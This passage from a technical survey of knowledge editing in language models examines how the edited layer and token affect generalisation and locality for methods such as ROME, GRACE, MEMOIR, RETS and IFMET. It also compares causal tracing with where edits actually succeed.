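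This step needs scaling. Without it, locality fell to 7%, because long vectors pulled unrelated inputs towards the wrong keys. The size of the improvement is still surprising, because with these settings the step can push a rephrasing over the threshold only if its similarity to a dominant key is already at least about 0.82. Either most of the rephrasings that HoReN gained were already just short of a match, or the versions also differed in some other way.

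Even so, the experiment shows that GRACE's poor generalisation at a late layer is weak evidence against editing that layer. Layer 29 contained the information needed to recognise most rephrasings, but GRACE's distance measure did not capture it. A layer sweep using Euclidean distance therefore partly measures how well that distance suits each layer.

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result with another kind of match. It adds a side memory at layer 27 of 32 in LLaMA-3-8B. For each edit, it records which 4,096 of the layer's 14,336 neurons are most active on average over the prompt. A new input activates an edit if at least 40% of its own most active neurons are on that edit's list. Two random lists would share about 29%, so the threshold is not far above chance, but locality was still 100% after 1,000 zsRE edits. Generalisation was 85%, compared with 64%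 for WISE and 37% for GRACE.

In one variant, the list of neurons depended on the exact input, so rephrasing the input produced an unrelated set. Edit success stayed at 95%, but generalisation fell to 31%, even though both versions used the same layer. Like HoReN, the version that generalised better largely ignores how strongly the neurons are active and compares the overall activation pattern.

Comparisons between these papers are less reliable than comparisons within them. Fang and colleagues report 2% generalisation for GRACE in LLaMA-3-8B after 1,000 zsRE edits, while the MEMOIR experiments gave 37%. That gap is larger than many differences between layers. The MEMOIR figure is the best of three starting radii, whereas the HoReN experiments used one, and other details of the set-up may also have differed.

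These later methods took their choice of layer from earlier work. Fang and colleagues edited the same layer in each model for GRACE, WISE and HoReN, following what they describe as the convention of editing a late feed-forward layer. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that the layer is best for any of the methods. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) departs from the convention by editing the language model's final layer by default, and it uses cosine distance for GRACE.

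Comparing layers using length-scaled vectors and a separate threshold for each layer would be a fairer test of depth. The test would also need unrelated questions that resemble the edited ones. On WikiBigEdit, where the locality questions share subjects with the edited facts, HoReN's locality after 1,000 edits was only 65%, compared with 99% on zsRE. Its generalisation on WikiBigEdit was 75%.

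## Edits keyed to a subject's name in GPT-style models

GRACE and WISE apply an edit to a given input either fully or not at all. ROME writes the edit into a weight matrix, so every later input receives some fraction of the change. The fraction depends on how closely the input's activations match those of the edited subject. A short calculation gives it exactly, so ROME is a good method for studying why generalisation changes with depth.

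### How ROME computes an edit

Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The headquarters of Gazi University is in Ankara", the subject is Gazi University, the relation is the location of its headquarters, and the object is Ankara. To change the object to Glasgow, ROME needs a key k* that identifies the subject and a value v* that leads the model to answer "Glasgow".

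The key is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, when the model has processed the whole name. Meng and colleagues average this pattern over about twenty short texts with random openings, so that the key depends less on the words before the name. In GPT-2 XL, leaving out the openings lowered the combined CounterFact score from 89.2 to 86.1.

To find the value, Meng and colleagues adjust a trial feed-forward output z at the same token for up to 20 steps to reduce

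L(z) = −log P_z("Glasgow" | prompt) + λ·KL

The first term falls as "Glasgow" becomes more probable, again averaged over random openings. The second term, weighted by λ, measures how far the model's predictions for "Gazi University is a" have moved from the original ones. This penalty discourages edits that turn the university into something else, but it doesn't always prevent them. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

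The last step is to change the feed-forward layer's second weight matrix W so that it maps k* to v* and otherwise changes as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already handles and the columns of V its outputs for them. Meng and colleagues assume that W minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖², which implies

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix has to minimise the same error while also satisfying W_new k* = v*. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ to enforce this constraint, the condition becomes

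W_new KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives (W_new − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and so

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Substituting this into the constraint gives Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). The full set of keys a layer handles is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 activation patterns in Wikipedia text, up to a constant factor that cancels in the update. The whole edit takes about two seconds in GPT-2 XL.

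### The sweep over layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues tested ROME in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, varying the layer they edited and the prompt token they took the key from. Edits worked best when the key came from the last token of the subject's name. At that token, generalisation and locality both peaked in the middle layers, with the best generalisation at layer 18. Edits keyed to earlier or later tokens did badly on generalisation, locality or both.

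Causal tracing, which looks for the hidden states that carry a fact, had also found the largest effect of the feed-forward layers close to layer 18. In the main experiment, 7,500 CounterFact edits at this layer had 100% edit success, 96.4% generalisation and 75.4% locality, compared with 78.1% locality for the unedited model.

This sweep conflicts with the BART result, in which the last decoder layer generalised best. ROME's best layer in GPT-2 XL has 29 layers above it. The two experiments differ in model, method, test data and the token at which the edit acts. A BART patch acts where the model is about to produce the answer, while ROME acts at a name that usually comes several tokens earlier.

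ROME also can't handle every kind of rewording, because it acts at the subject's name. An edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle" doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", because that prompt doesn't mention the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues note that changing both statements takes two edits.

### How much of the edit a rephrased prompt receives

Suppose a rephrased prompt produces the key k' at the subject's last token. The edited layer's output there is

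W_new k' = Wk' + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk' = Wk' + s(v* − Wk*)

where

s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k') / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The same fraction, s, determines how much a ROME edit affects other tokens. The rephrased prompt receives s times the intended change, v* − Wk*. If C is the identity matrix and the two keys have equal length, s is their cosine similarity, so at a similarity of 0.80 the prompt receives 80% of the intended change.

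In a real model, C is not the identity, so s can be very different from the cosine similarity. Suppose a key has only two numbers, the first is large for nearly all text, and C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The keys (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but s = (9/9 − 1) / (9/9 + 1) = 0, so an edit to the first key has no effect on the second. This happens because the inverse of C gives less weight to whatever most keys have in common.

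Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the same fraction to study how edits interfere with other facts. They describe it as a normalised dot product after whitening, a transformation that gives the keys equal variance in every direction. In the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama models they examined, the fraction for pairs of different facts was usually close to zero at every layer, but a minority of pairs overlapped strongly. Facts were further apart in larger models. The fraction therefore affects both generalisation and locality. It should be high for rephrasings of the edited fact and near zero for everything else.

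A rephrasing can produce the new answer without receiving the full change. Suppose the original model scores "Glasgow" 3 points below "Ankara", the full edit puts it 5 points above, and the later layers respond in proportion. With s = 0.8, "Glasgow" leads by 3.4 points, and with s = 0.5 it still leads by 1. The old answer returns only when s falls below 0.375. Generalisation can therefore stay high while key similarity declines, then drop quickly once many rephrasings fall below their thresholds.

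In a GPT-style model, only the subject's name and the words before it can affect the key, because no token receives information from later ones. "Gazi University is headquartered in" and "Gazi University has its main office in" produce the same key at the end of the name, so the edit changes the hidden state there in the same way for both. If the edit works for one and not the other, the cause must be how the rest of the model uses the changed hidden state. A key mismatch can explain a failure only when the rephrasing changes the name or the words before it.

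Rephrasing a subject's name can change its key substantially. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, asked a language model to rephrase subjects from 100 CounterFact edits, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", and compared the whitened keys in LLaMA-2. The similarity generally fell from 1.0 to below 0.4. When they kept the name and put 512 tokens of unrelated text before it, the similarity fell to between 0.2 and 0.9. The keys of some unrelated people, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, also overlapped, so making the edit respond to weaker matches would damage locality.

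### Editing GPT-J at layers 5 to 20

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested how ROME's generalisation changes with depth in the 28-layer GPT-J. They made each edit at layer 5, 10, 15 or 20 and scored the results on 100 CounterFact edits and a selection of two-hop questions from MQuAKE. For the two-hop questions, they edited either the fact needed for the first step (240 cases) or the fact needed for the second (359 cases). Before testing these questions, they asked the model about the edited fact alone in new words.

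The table gives the results in per cent. The last two columns show how often the model answered the reworded MQuAKE question correctly.

| Layer edited | CounterFact edit success | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact locality | Reworded question, first-step facts | Reworded question, second-step facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 28 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 76.3 | 92.5 | 79.7 |
| 10 of 28 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 69.3 | 89.6 | 72.1 |
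| 15 of 28 | 97.0 | 92.5 | 65.6 | 72.5 | 52.6 |
| 20 of 28 | 94.0 | 73.0 | 65.6 | 31.7 | 28.1 |

Edit success fell by only 6 points between layers 5 and 20, while generalisation on CounterFact fell by 26.5 points. Layer 5 was best or joint best on every measure in the table. With 100 edits, the difference in CounterFact generalisation between layers 5 and 10 is too small to mean much, but the drop by layer 20 is far larger than chance would produce.

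The decline was much steeper on MQuAKE, probably because the model had to generate the new answer there, rather than just rank it above the old one as on CounterFact.

ROME's generalisation in GPT-J gets worse towards the top, which is the opposite of the pattern in BART's decoder. He and colleagues did not test any layer below 5, so their results don't show that the very bottom is best. Generalisation could peak somewhere in the lower half, as it does in GPT-2 XL.

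### Whether mismatched keys cause the decline

To explain the decline, He and colleagues compared the subject's key in the original prompt with its key in the rephrased prompt, using the first 500 MQuAKE cases. The average cosine similarity fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25 of 28. Accuracy on the rephrased questions fell in a similar pattern. They conclude that the growing mismatch "partially drives" the loss of generalisation.

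The keys plausibly grow less similar from layer to layer because each layer's attention can add more information from the words before the subject, and those words often differ between the two prompts. By the derivation above, a weaker match between the keys reduces how much of the edit is applied.

However, the parallel curves don't prove that one causes the other, since anything else that worsens steadily with depth would produce the same correlation. For example, a deeper edit leaves fewer layers to use it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that changing the subject's hidden state in the top third of a model came too late to change the answer, and layer 20 of 28 is close to that region. An edit there could fail on a rephrasing even if the keys matched perfectly.

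The fall in edit success from 100% to 94% supports the same conclusion. Success is measured on the prompt used to make the edit, so a mismatch between that prompt and its rephrasing can't explain the fall. Something else must also get worse with depth, and it may affect rephrasings more because ROME optimises the value on the original wording.

In the GPT-2 XL sweep, generalisation peaked at layer 18 of 48, which is another reason to doubt that matching is the whole explanation. If keys match best near the input, matching alone would favour the bottom layer. The lowest layers may not yet have combined the tokens of a name into a usable representation of the subject, but the sweep didn't test this.

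The similarity measure is also only an approximation. He and colleagues used ordinary cosine similarity, which leaves out C and the lengths of the keys, and they compared only layer averages. It would be more convincing to calculate s for every rephrasing at layer 20 and check whether the edit fails mainly where s is low. A direct test would add the full change v* − Wk* by hand at the subject's last token in each rephrased prompt. If generalisation then rose to its level at layer 5, the mismatch would be the cause.

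Yan and colleagues come closer to such a test, although they did not vary the layer. They trained a small network to adjust the keys so that different forms of a subject's name produced similar keys, and added a gate to keep the edit from affecting other inputs. Adding this network to ROME and three related methods raised success on reworded or otherwise altered prompts by up to 66.4 percentage points, while locality changed by less than 1.6 points. Mismatched keys therefore cause many failures at the layers people normally edit. It is still unknown whether they also cause most of the decline between layers 5 and 20.

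### Why two-hop questions need facts in the right order

The best layer also depends on what the model has to do with the edited fact. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", for example, the model first has to identify the Burj Khalifa and then recall that it is in the United Arab Emirates. The Burj Khalifa is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but does not appear in the question.

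Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied where models carry out these two steps. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and removed those that a model could complete without the song title or without the word "performer". To test what a hidden state represented, they inserted it into a different prompt that led the model to name and describe an entity. If the model then described John Lennon, the bridge entity in this example, the hidden state already contained that entity.

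In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge entity first appeared at the end of "Imagine" at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer, Yoko Ono, first appeared at the last token of the prompt at layer 16.9. In the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B, the averages were 5.4 and 14.1. These averages cover only the cases where the method found the entity. For the bridge entity in LLaMA 2 13B, that was 49% of the questions the model answered correctly. Blocking attention between the two positions indicated that the information moved to the last token mainly in the middle layers.

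This order creates a problem when the second fact is available only in the lower layers, because the computation has already moved past them by the time the model has identified the bridge entity and passed it to the last token. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and continuing from there, which gave the model another chance to use the lower layers. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the questions that models had got wrong despite knowing both facts. The researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted it as corrected if any pair worked, so the figures reflect the best choice of layers for each question.

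The same problem affects edits. An edit that changes the tallest building to the Eiffel Tower affects the first step in answering which country the tallest building is in. It helps to make this edit early, so that later layers can recall that the Eiffel Tower is in France. An edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain affects the second step, and making it at layer 5 can't help if the model identifies the Burj Khalifa only at layer 10.

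The two-hop results of He and colleagues follow this pattern. The table gives percentage accuracy on two-hop questions, and locality on CounterFact. The lower rows give the results of editing several layers at once.

| Layers edited, out of 28 | Two-hop accuracy, first fact edited | Two-hop accuracy, second fact edited | CounterFact locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
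| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 20 | 27.5 | 6.4 | 60.8 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 50.8 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4 | 16.2 | 38.8 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

When only one layer was edited, first-step edits worked best at layer 5 and second-step edits worked best at layer 20, even though edits at layer 20 generalised poorly. He et al. adjusted for this by dividing two-hop accuracy by accuracy on the edited fact alone. Calculated from the figures in the two tables, this ratio rises from 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20 for second-step edits, and falls from 31% to 10% for first-step edits.

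The best single-layer result for second-step edits was only 10%. One likely reason is that the edit's key comes from the end of the name "Burj Khalifa", which the two-hop question never mentions. The model has to work out the bridge entity internally, and the resulting activations may only partly resemble those the written name produces.

### Copying an edit into six layers

A user who edits a fact can't know whether later questions will need it as a first or second step. He et al. therefore propose putting copies of the same edit in several layers. They run ROME separately at each chosen layer of the original model and load all the edited matrices together. Average two-hop accuracy rose from 16.1% with layer 5 alone to 31.6% with six copies.

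However, locality on CounterFact fell sharply, from 76.3% to 17.0%, so the edit changed the answer for most neighbouring subjects. A fluency score, which drops when generated text becomes repetitive, fell from 621 to 290. A probable cause is that each copy was designed to produce the whole change on its own, so six together make far too large a change. Most later methods that edit several layers avoid this by calculating one overall change and dividing it among the layers, as *SUIT* (2025) describes.

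The loss of locality also makes the improvement harder to interpret. All of it came from second-step edits, for which accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. In these edits, the correct answer to the two-hop question is the edited object itself. If the edit places the Burj Khalifa in Spain, the correct answer is "Spain", and a model that outputs "Spain" for almost any question about location will get it right without combining any facts. In first-step edits, the correct answer is something else, and accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3% with the extra copies.

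He and colleagues found related behaviour in the first-step cases. Edited models often gave the edited object, such as "Eiffel Tower", when the question asked for its country. Of the questions a model would have answered correctly if it had been unable to give that intermediate answer, the unedited model got 3.2% wrong. The figure rose to 29.8% after an edit at layer 5, and was 55.8% with six copies.

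The results for two copies also don't fit a simple account based on order. Copies at layers 5 and 20 should together cover both steps, but second-step accuracy was 6.4%, lower than with layer 20 alone. He and colleagues argue that more copies help because some then sit late enough for the second step and early enough to generalise well. Researchers could test how much of the gain comes from this and how much from indiscriminate answers by asking two-hop questions of the same type that lead to an unedited bridge entity. A properly targeted edit should not change those answers.

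### A second edit at the end of the prompt

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, first studied unedited GPT-J with the logit lens. At the last token of a two-hop prompt, the signal for the bridge entity peaked at layers 15 to 17 of 28, and the signal for the final answer peaked at layers 21 to 24. Reducing the bridge entity's signal at layers 17 to 19 made the final answer less probable, while removing an unrelated token's signal did not.

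They repeated the test on feed-forward outputs alone and found an effect at layers 17 to 21. They interpret this to mean that the model recalls a fact in lower feed-forward layers at the subject's name when the prompt names the subject, but in higher layers at the last token when it has to infer the subject. An ordinary ROME-style edit changes only the recall in lower layers.

An experiment with PMET, a relative of ROME that edits several layers, supports this. After PMET edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J's 28 layers, the model correctly answered 64.3% of two-hop questions when the edited fact was the first step, but only 2.9% when it was the second.

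Their method, IFMET, therefore edits each fact twice. To change Spain's capital to Hartford, for example, IFMET first applies PMET to layers 3 to 8 at the last token of the subject, with the prompt "The capital city of Spain is". It then edits layers 16 to 20 at the last token of a two-hop prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The fact that Barcelona is in Spain comes from the database Wikidata.

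On MQuAKE, average accuracy rose from 11.2% with PMET to 23.0% with IFMET. Most of the improvement came from questions whose edited facts were at the end of the chain, where accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4%. Accuracy barely changed for edits in the middle of a longer chain.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a smaller set of questions. These results separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the prompt.

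| Version | Multi-hop accuracy | Edit success |
|---|---|---|
| PMET, layers 3–8 only | 15.9 | 88.2 |
| IFMET | 28.4 | 99.6 |
| Without the first edit | 23.1 | 66.6 |
| Second edit uses the ordinary prompt | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Second edit goes into the lower layers | 15.1 | 99.6 |

The improvement from the second edit required both the two-hop prompt and the higher layers. The two-hop prompt did not help in the lower layers, and the ordinary prompt helped only a little in the higher layers.

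The size of the benefit is less certain. The two-hop prompts used for editing contain the same types of relation as the test questions, so some of the gain may come from practice on similar wording. Each edit also needs a suitable extra fact, although Zhang and colleagues found that the model can supply one.

### Editing at the last token of the relation

IFMET still relies on an edit at the subject's name, which has another weakness even for simple questions. If the relation comes later in the prompt, the key at the subject's name contains no information about it. The key at "Lionel Messi" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about language or football, so the edit changes the hidden state in both cases.

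In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" with "Chinese". When asked which club Messi played for, the edited model answered Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona. The edit had spread to other facts about Messi. CounterFact's usual locality prompts don't test for this because they concern different subjects.

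Their method, RETS, takes the key from the last token of the relation, here "of". By then the model has read both the subject and the relation. The disadvantage is that many prompts about other people also end in "is a native speaker of" and may produce similar keys. RETS therefore replaces C in ROME's update with

C + K_r K_rᵀ

where the columns of K_r are keys from prompts with the same relation and different subjects. Adding them penalises changes to those prompts, so they receive a smaller fraction of the edit. Without this addition, locality on other subjects was only 35.1% in GPT-2 XL and 23.7% in GPT-J.

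To choose a layer, Liu and colleagues examined the hidden state at the last relation token in GPT-2 XL and counted how many of its 50 most probable words suited the relation. The share rose from the bottom of the model to layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. They also ran a layer sweep with 50 prompts, in which RETS gave unstable results in the lower half and steadier ones from the middle-to-late layers upwards. They chose layer 36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, layer 18 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 23 of 32 in Llama-2 7B.

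The table compares RETS with ROME on CounterFact, in per cent. The last column covers other facts about the edited subject.

| Model | Method | Generalisation | Locality, other subjects | Locality, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
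| Llama-2 7B | RETS | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

RETS protected other facts about the subject much better, but it lost about 20 to 25 points of generalisation. This loss is expected because RETS takes its key from the end of the relation. A rephrasing usually keeps the subject's name and changes the words that express the relation, so that key changes more than one taken at the name. The generated text also became more repetitive, with fluency in GPT-J falling from 621 to 542. RETS is therefore a better choice than ROME when an edit must not disturb other facts about the same person, but not when the new fact must still be recalled from reworded prompts.

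An edit at the subject's name needs an earlier layer than an edit at the last relation token, which ends the prompt. The edit at the name can act as soon as the model has processed the name, and it needs enough layers above it to carry the change to the end of the prompt. The edit at the last relation token can depend on the subject only after attention has brought information about the subject to that token. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, layer 5 is therefore a good choice at the subject's name and layer 18 at the last relation token.

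This may also resolve much of the apparent conflict with BART. A BART patch acts on the vector from which the model predicts the next token of the answer, so it is positioned more like a RETS edit than a ROME edit. Upper layers can be better to edit at that position even if lower layers are better at the subject's name.

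## Where a fact is stored and where it can be changed

Meng and colleagues edited middle layers with ROME because they had found signs that GPT-2 XL recalls facts there. They assumed that to change a fact, one should edit the layer that stores it. Many later methods, known as locate-then-edit methods, share this assumption. The edits worked, but a successful edit at one layer is evidence that the layer stores the fact only if the same edit would fail at layers that don't store it.

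### Causal tracing in three runs

To locate a fact, Meng and colleagues run the model on the same prompt three times:

- **Clean run:** the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every hidden state.
- **Corrupted run:** they add random noise to the token vectors of "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model usually stops predicting "Seattle".
- **Restored run:** the noise stays, but they replace one hidden state with its saved clean version and let the later layers continue from there.

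If the restored state brings "Seattle" back, it carries information that the model needs for the answer. The effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Later studies often divide this by the whole loss:

fraction recovered = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

For a similar prompt in GPT-J, the clean probability was 0.923 and the corrupted probability was 0.001. A state that raised the probability to 0.462 would recover half the lost probability.

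Noise lowered the correct answer's probability in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, with the peak at layer 15 of 48. Restoring late-layer states at the prompt's last token also had strong effects, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from them. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6.

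Meng and colleagues then restored clean states while holding the feed-forward outputs at the same token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Low-layer states therefore matter mainly because the middle feed-forward layers later process them. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce the same loss. These results led them to propose that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

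Tracing measures the information in the hidden states, which doesn't show exactly where the weights store a fact. The state after layer 15, for example, includes everything the layers below have added. Tracing is also imprecise about depth, because one feed-forward layer contributes too little to measure and researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once. With a window of ten layers, they restore layers 1 to 10 to get the result for layer 5, but only layers 1 to 5 to get the result for layer 1. This makes layer 5 look more important than the layers below it.

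### Tracing a fact and then editing it elsewhere

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether a fact is best edited at the layer where it is stored. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, then used ROME to edit each one at nine of the model's 28 layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28). If so, an edit at layer 6 should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6.

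The size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well editing that layer worked. Many facts had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, such as at layers 1–3 or 16–20. ROME at layer 6 still had an average success score of 99%. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

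Hase and colleagues also used regression to compare how well the layer and the tracing effect predict edit success. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%.

Nearly all of the variance behind the 94.7% figure comes from the difference between the last layer, layer 28, and the other eight tested. ROME's average success was above 96% at each of those eight layers, while the regression's error figures imply that it was close to zero at layer 28. Edits to the last layer fail because no later attention layer can carry the change from the subject's name to the end of the prompt.

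The near-perfect success at the other layers also left little variation for tracing to predict, so the 0.1 points it added are weaker evidence than they appear. The success of layer 6 edits on facts that tracing had located in other layers is stronger evidence.

Generalisation varied more, so it is a fairer test of tracing. Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit raised the new answer's probability on rephrased prompts that kept the subject's name. For ROME, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in this score, and adding the tracing effect raised the figure to 30.3%. For fine-tuning a single layer, the figures were 6.1% and 6.3%. The combined regression let the effect of tracing differ from layer to layer, so ROME's small gain doesn't show that edits generalise better at layers with stronger tracing effects.

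One objection is that facts may be so spread out that every edit reaches a layer storing part of the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The choice of edit layer alone explained 92.7% of the variance in ROME's edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 92.9%. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE, and with a method that sets hidden states to zero instead of restoring them.

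### Erasing, strengthening and forcing a fact

Knowing where a fact is stored might matter more for removing it than for overwriting it, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems, each closer in some way to tracing. They used ROME, MEMIT on five layers, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and gives the percentage of variance in edit success that each regression explained.

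| Problem | Goal | ROME, layer alone | ROME, layer and tracing | Most that tracing added for any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inject an error | Make "Sweden" probable | 94.7 | 94.8 | 0.2 |
| Reverse the tracing | Make the corrupted run's answer probable | 29.4 | 31.0 | 1.5 |
| Erase the fact | Make "Spain" improbable | 85.7 | 85.8 | 0.3 |
| Strengthen the fact | Make "Spain" more probable | 88.0 | 88.0 | 1.1 |
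| Force the fact | Make "Spain" probable despite noise on the subject | 42.2 | 42.5 | 3.2 |

Tracing helped most when the edit had to work on the same noisy input as tracing, a problem with little practical use. Even then, editing an early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than following the tracing results. On rephrased prompts, tracing added at most 2.7 points for any problem or method.

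Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what earlier or later layers contribute. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any given fact. If so, tracing may correctly show which layer recalls a fact without ruling out changing it in others.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal leaves a puzzle, because it is surprising that a fact can enter the residual stream at so many depths. Arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers damages it badly, so later layers seem to depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

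### Averages over many facts

Meng and colleagues compared averages, and their layer sweep peaked close to the layers that tracing had identified, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Both results can hold if most facts have the same best layer for editing, as *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* reports. Tracing might then find the right region on average, while differences in tracing results between facts would not show where to edit each one.

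How well average edit success agrees with average tracing effects depends on the model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, with attention in both directions. They moved a four-layer MEMIT edit up through each model and compared the two averages. The rank correlation was 0.98 in the 32-layer LLaDA but only 0.33 in the 28-layer Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect declined after the early-to-middle layers, while edits kept working over a much wider range.

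A faulty tracing method is unlikely to explain why the layers where Dream recalls facts are a poor guide to where edits succeed. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one that removes feed-forward outputs, each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream. Dream starts from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, and tracing points to the same general region in both models. Yet the best four layers for editing, judged by edit success and generalisation, were 4–7 of 28 in Dream and 7–10 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Park and Jo therefore chose the layers for each model by testing edits directly.

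Tracing has been more useful for choosing the token. In LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA, edits at the subject's last token succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% at its first token and 41% just after the subject. But in DiffuGPT-m, a small model, the tracing effect was strongest at the subject's first token, while edits still worked best at its last token.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing layers selected by tracing with editing the last three layers in Gemma 3. The editor uses trained networks to produce its weight changes. Generalisation was 93.3% with the traced layers and 93.1% with the last three. On a stricter generalisation test, the scores were 75.0% and 70.9%. The comparison doesn't include a fixed set of middle layers, so tracing may have helped only because it moved the edit away from the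 last layers.

### Editing the layers that look a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they attribute this to the kind of localisation it performs. Tracing scores a component by its effect on the final answer, so a component can score highly either because it retrieves the fact or because it carries an already retrieved fact to the output. Editing the output stage may change the answer in one format but leave the fact available in others.

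Guo and colleagues therefore looked for the layers that retrieve the fact. They studied Gemma-7B (28 layers), Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Llama-3-8B (32 layers), starting with a dataset that linked each of 1,567 athletes to one of three sports. They trained a probe on each layer to predict an athlete's sport. Probe accuracy rose sharply over layers 2–7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2–8 in the other two models, so they treated the feed-forward parts of these layers as the lookup stage.

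CounterFact has too many possible answers for such a probe, so they first identified the components that directly affect the final scores, and then the feed-forward layers whose output those components depend on most. They treated these layers as the lookup stage.

Next, they fine-tuned only the selected components, with extra training terms to preserve other facts and general language ability. For comparison, they trained components chosen by causal tracing, by a faster approximation of it called attribution patching, or at random, each with about the same number of weights. They also tried training all the feed-forward layers and training the whole model.

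The table shows what happened when they tried to remove the sport of every basketball player. The first two columns give the percentage of players whose sport the model still identified, so lower is better. The last gives accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Components trained | Original prompt format | Multiple-choice format | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
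| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Chosen at random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Training the parts of the model chosen by attribution patching seemed to work perfectly in the original format, but the model could still identify most of the players' sports when the question became multiple choice. Training the lookup layers removed much more of that knowledge. Training the whole model came fairly close to that result but slightly reduced general knowledge.

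Guo and colleagues also edited models to assign a new, false sport to 16 or 64 athletes. Every kind of localisation did about equally well in the format used for training. In the multiple-choice format, edits to the lookup layers beat the other localisations by more than 40% at producing the new answer. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the old answers after lookup edits and up to 63% after edits chosen by tracing. Simpler baselines that trained the whole model, all feed-forward layers or random components were competitive with lookup edits on this test.

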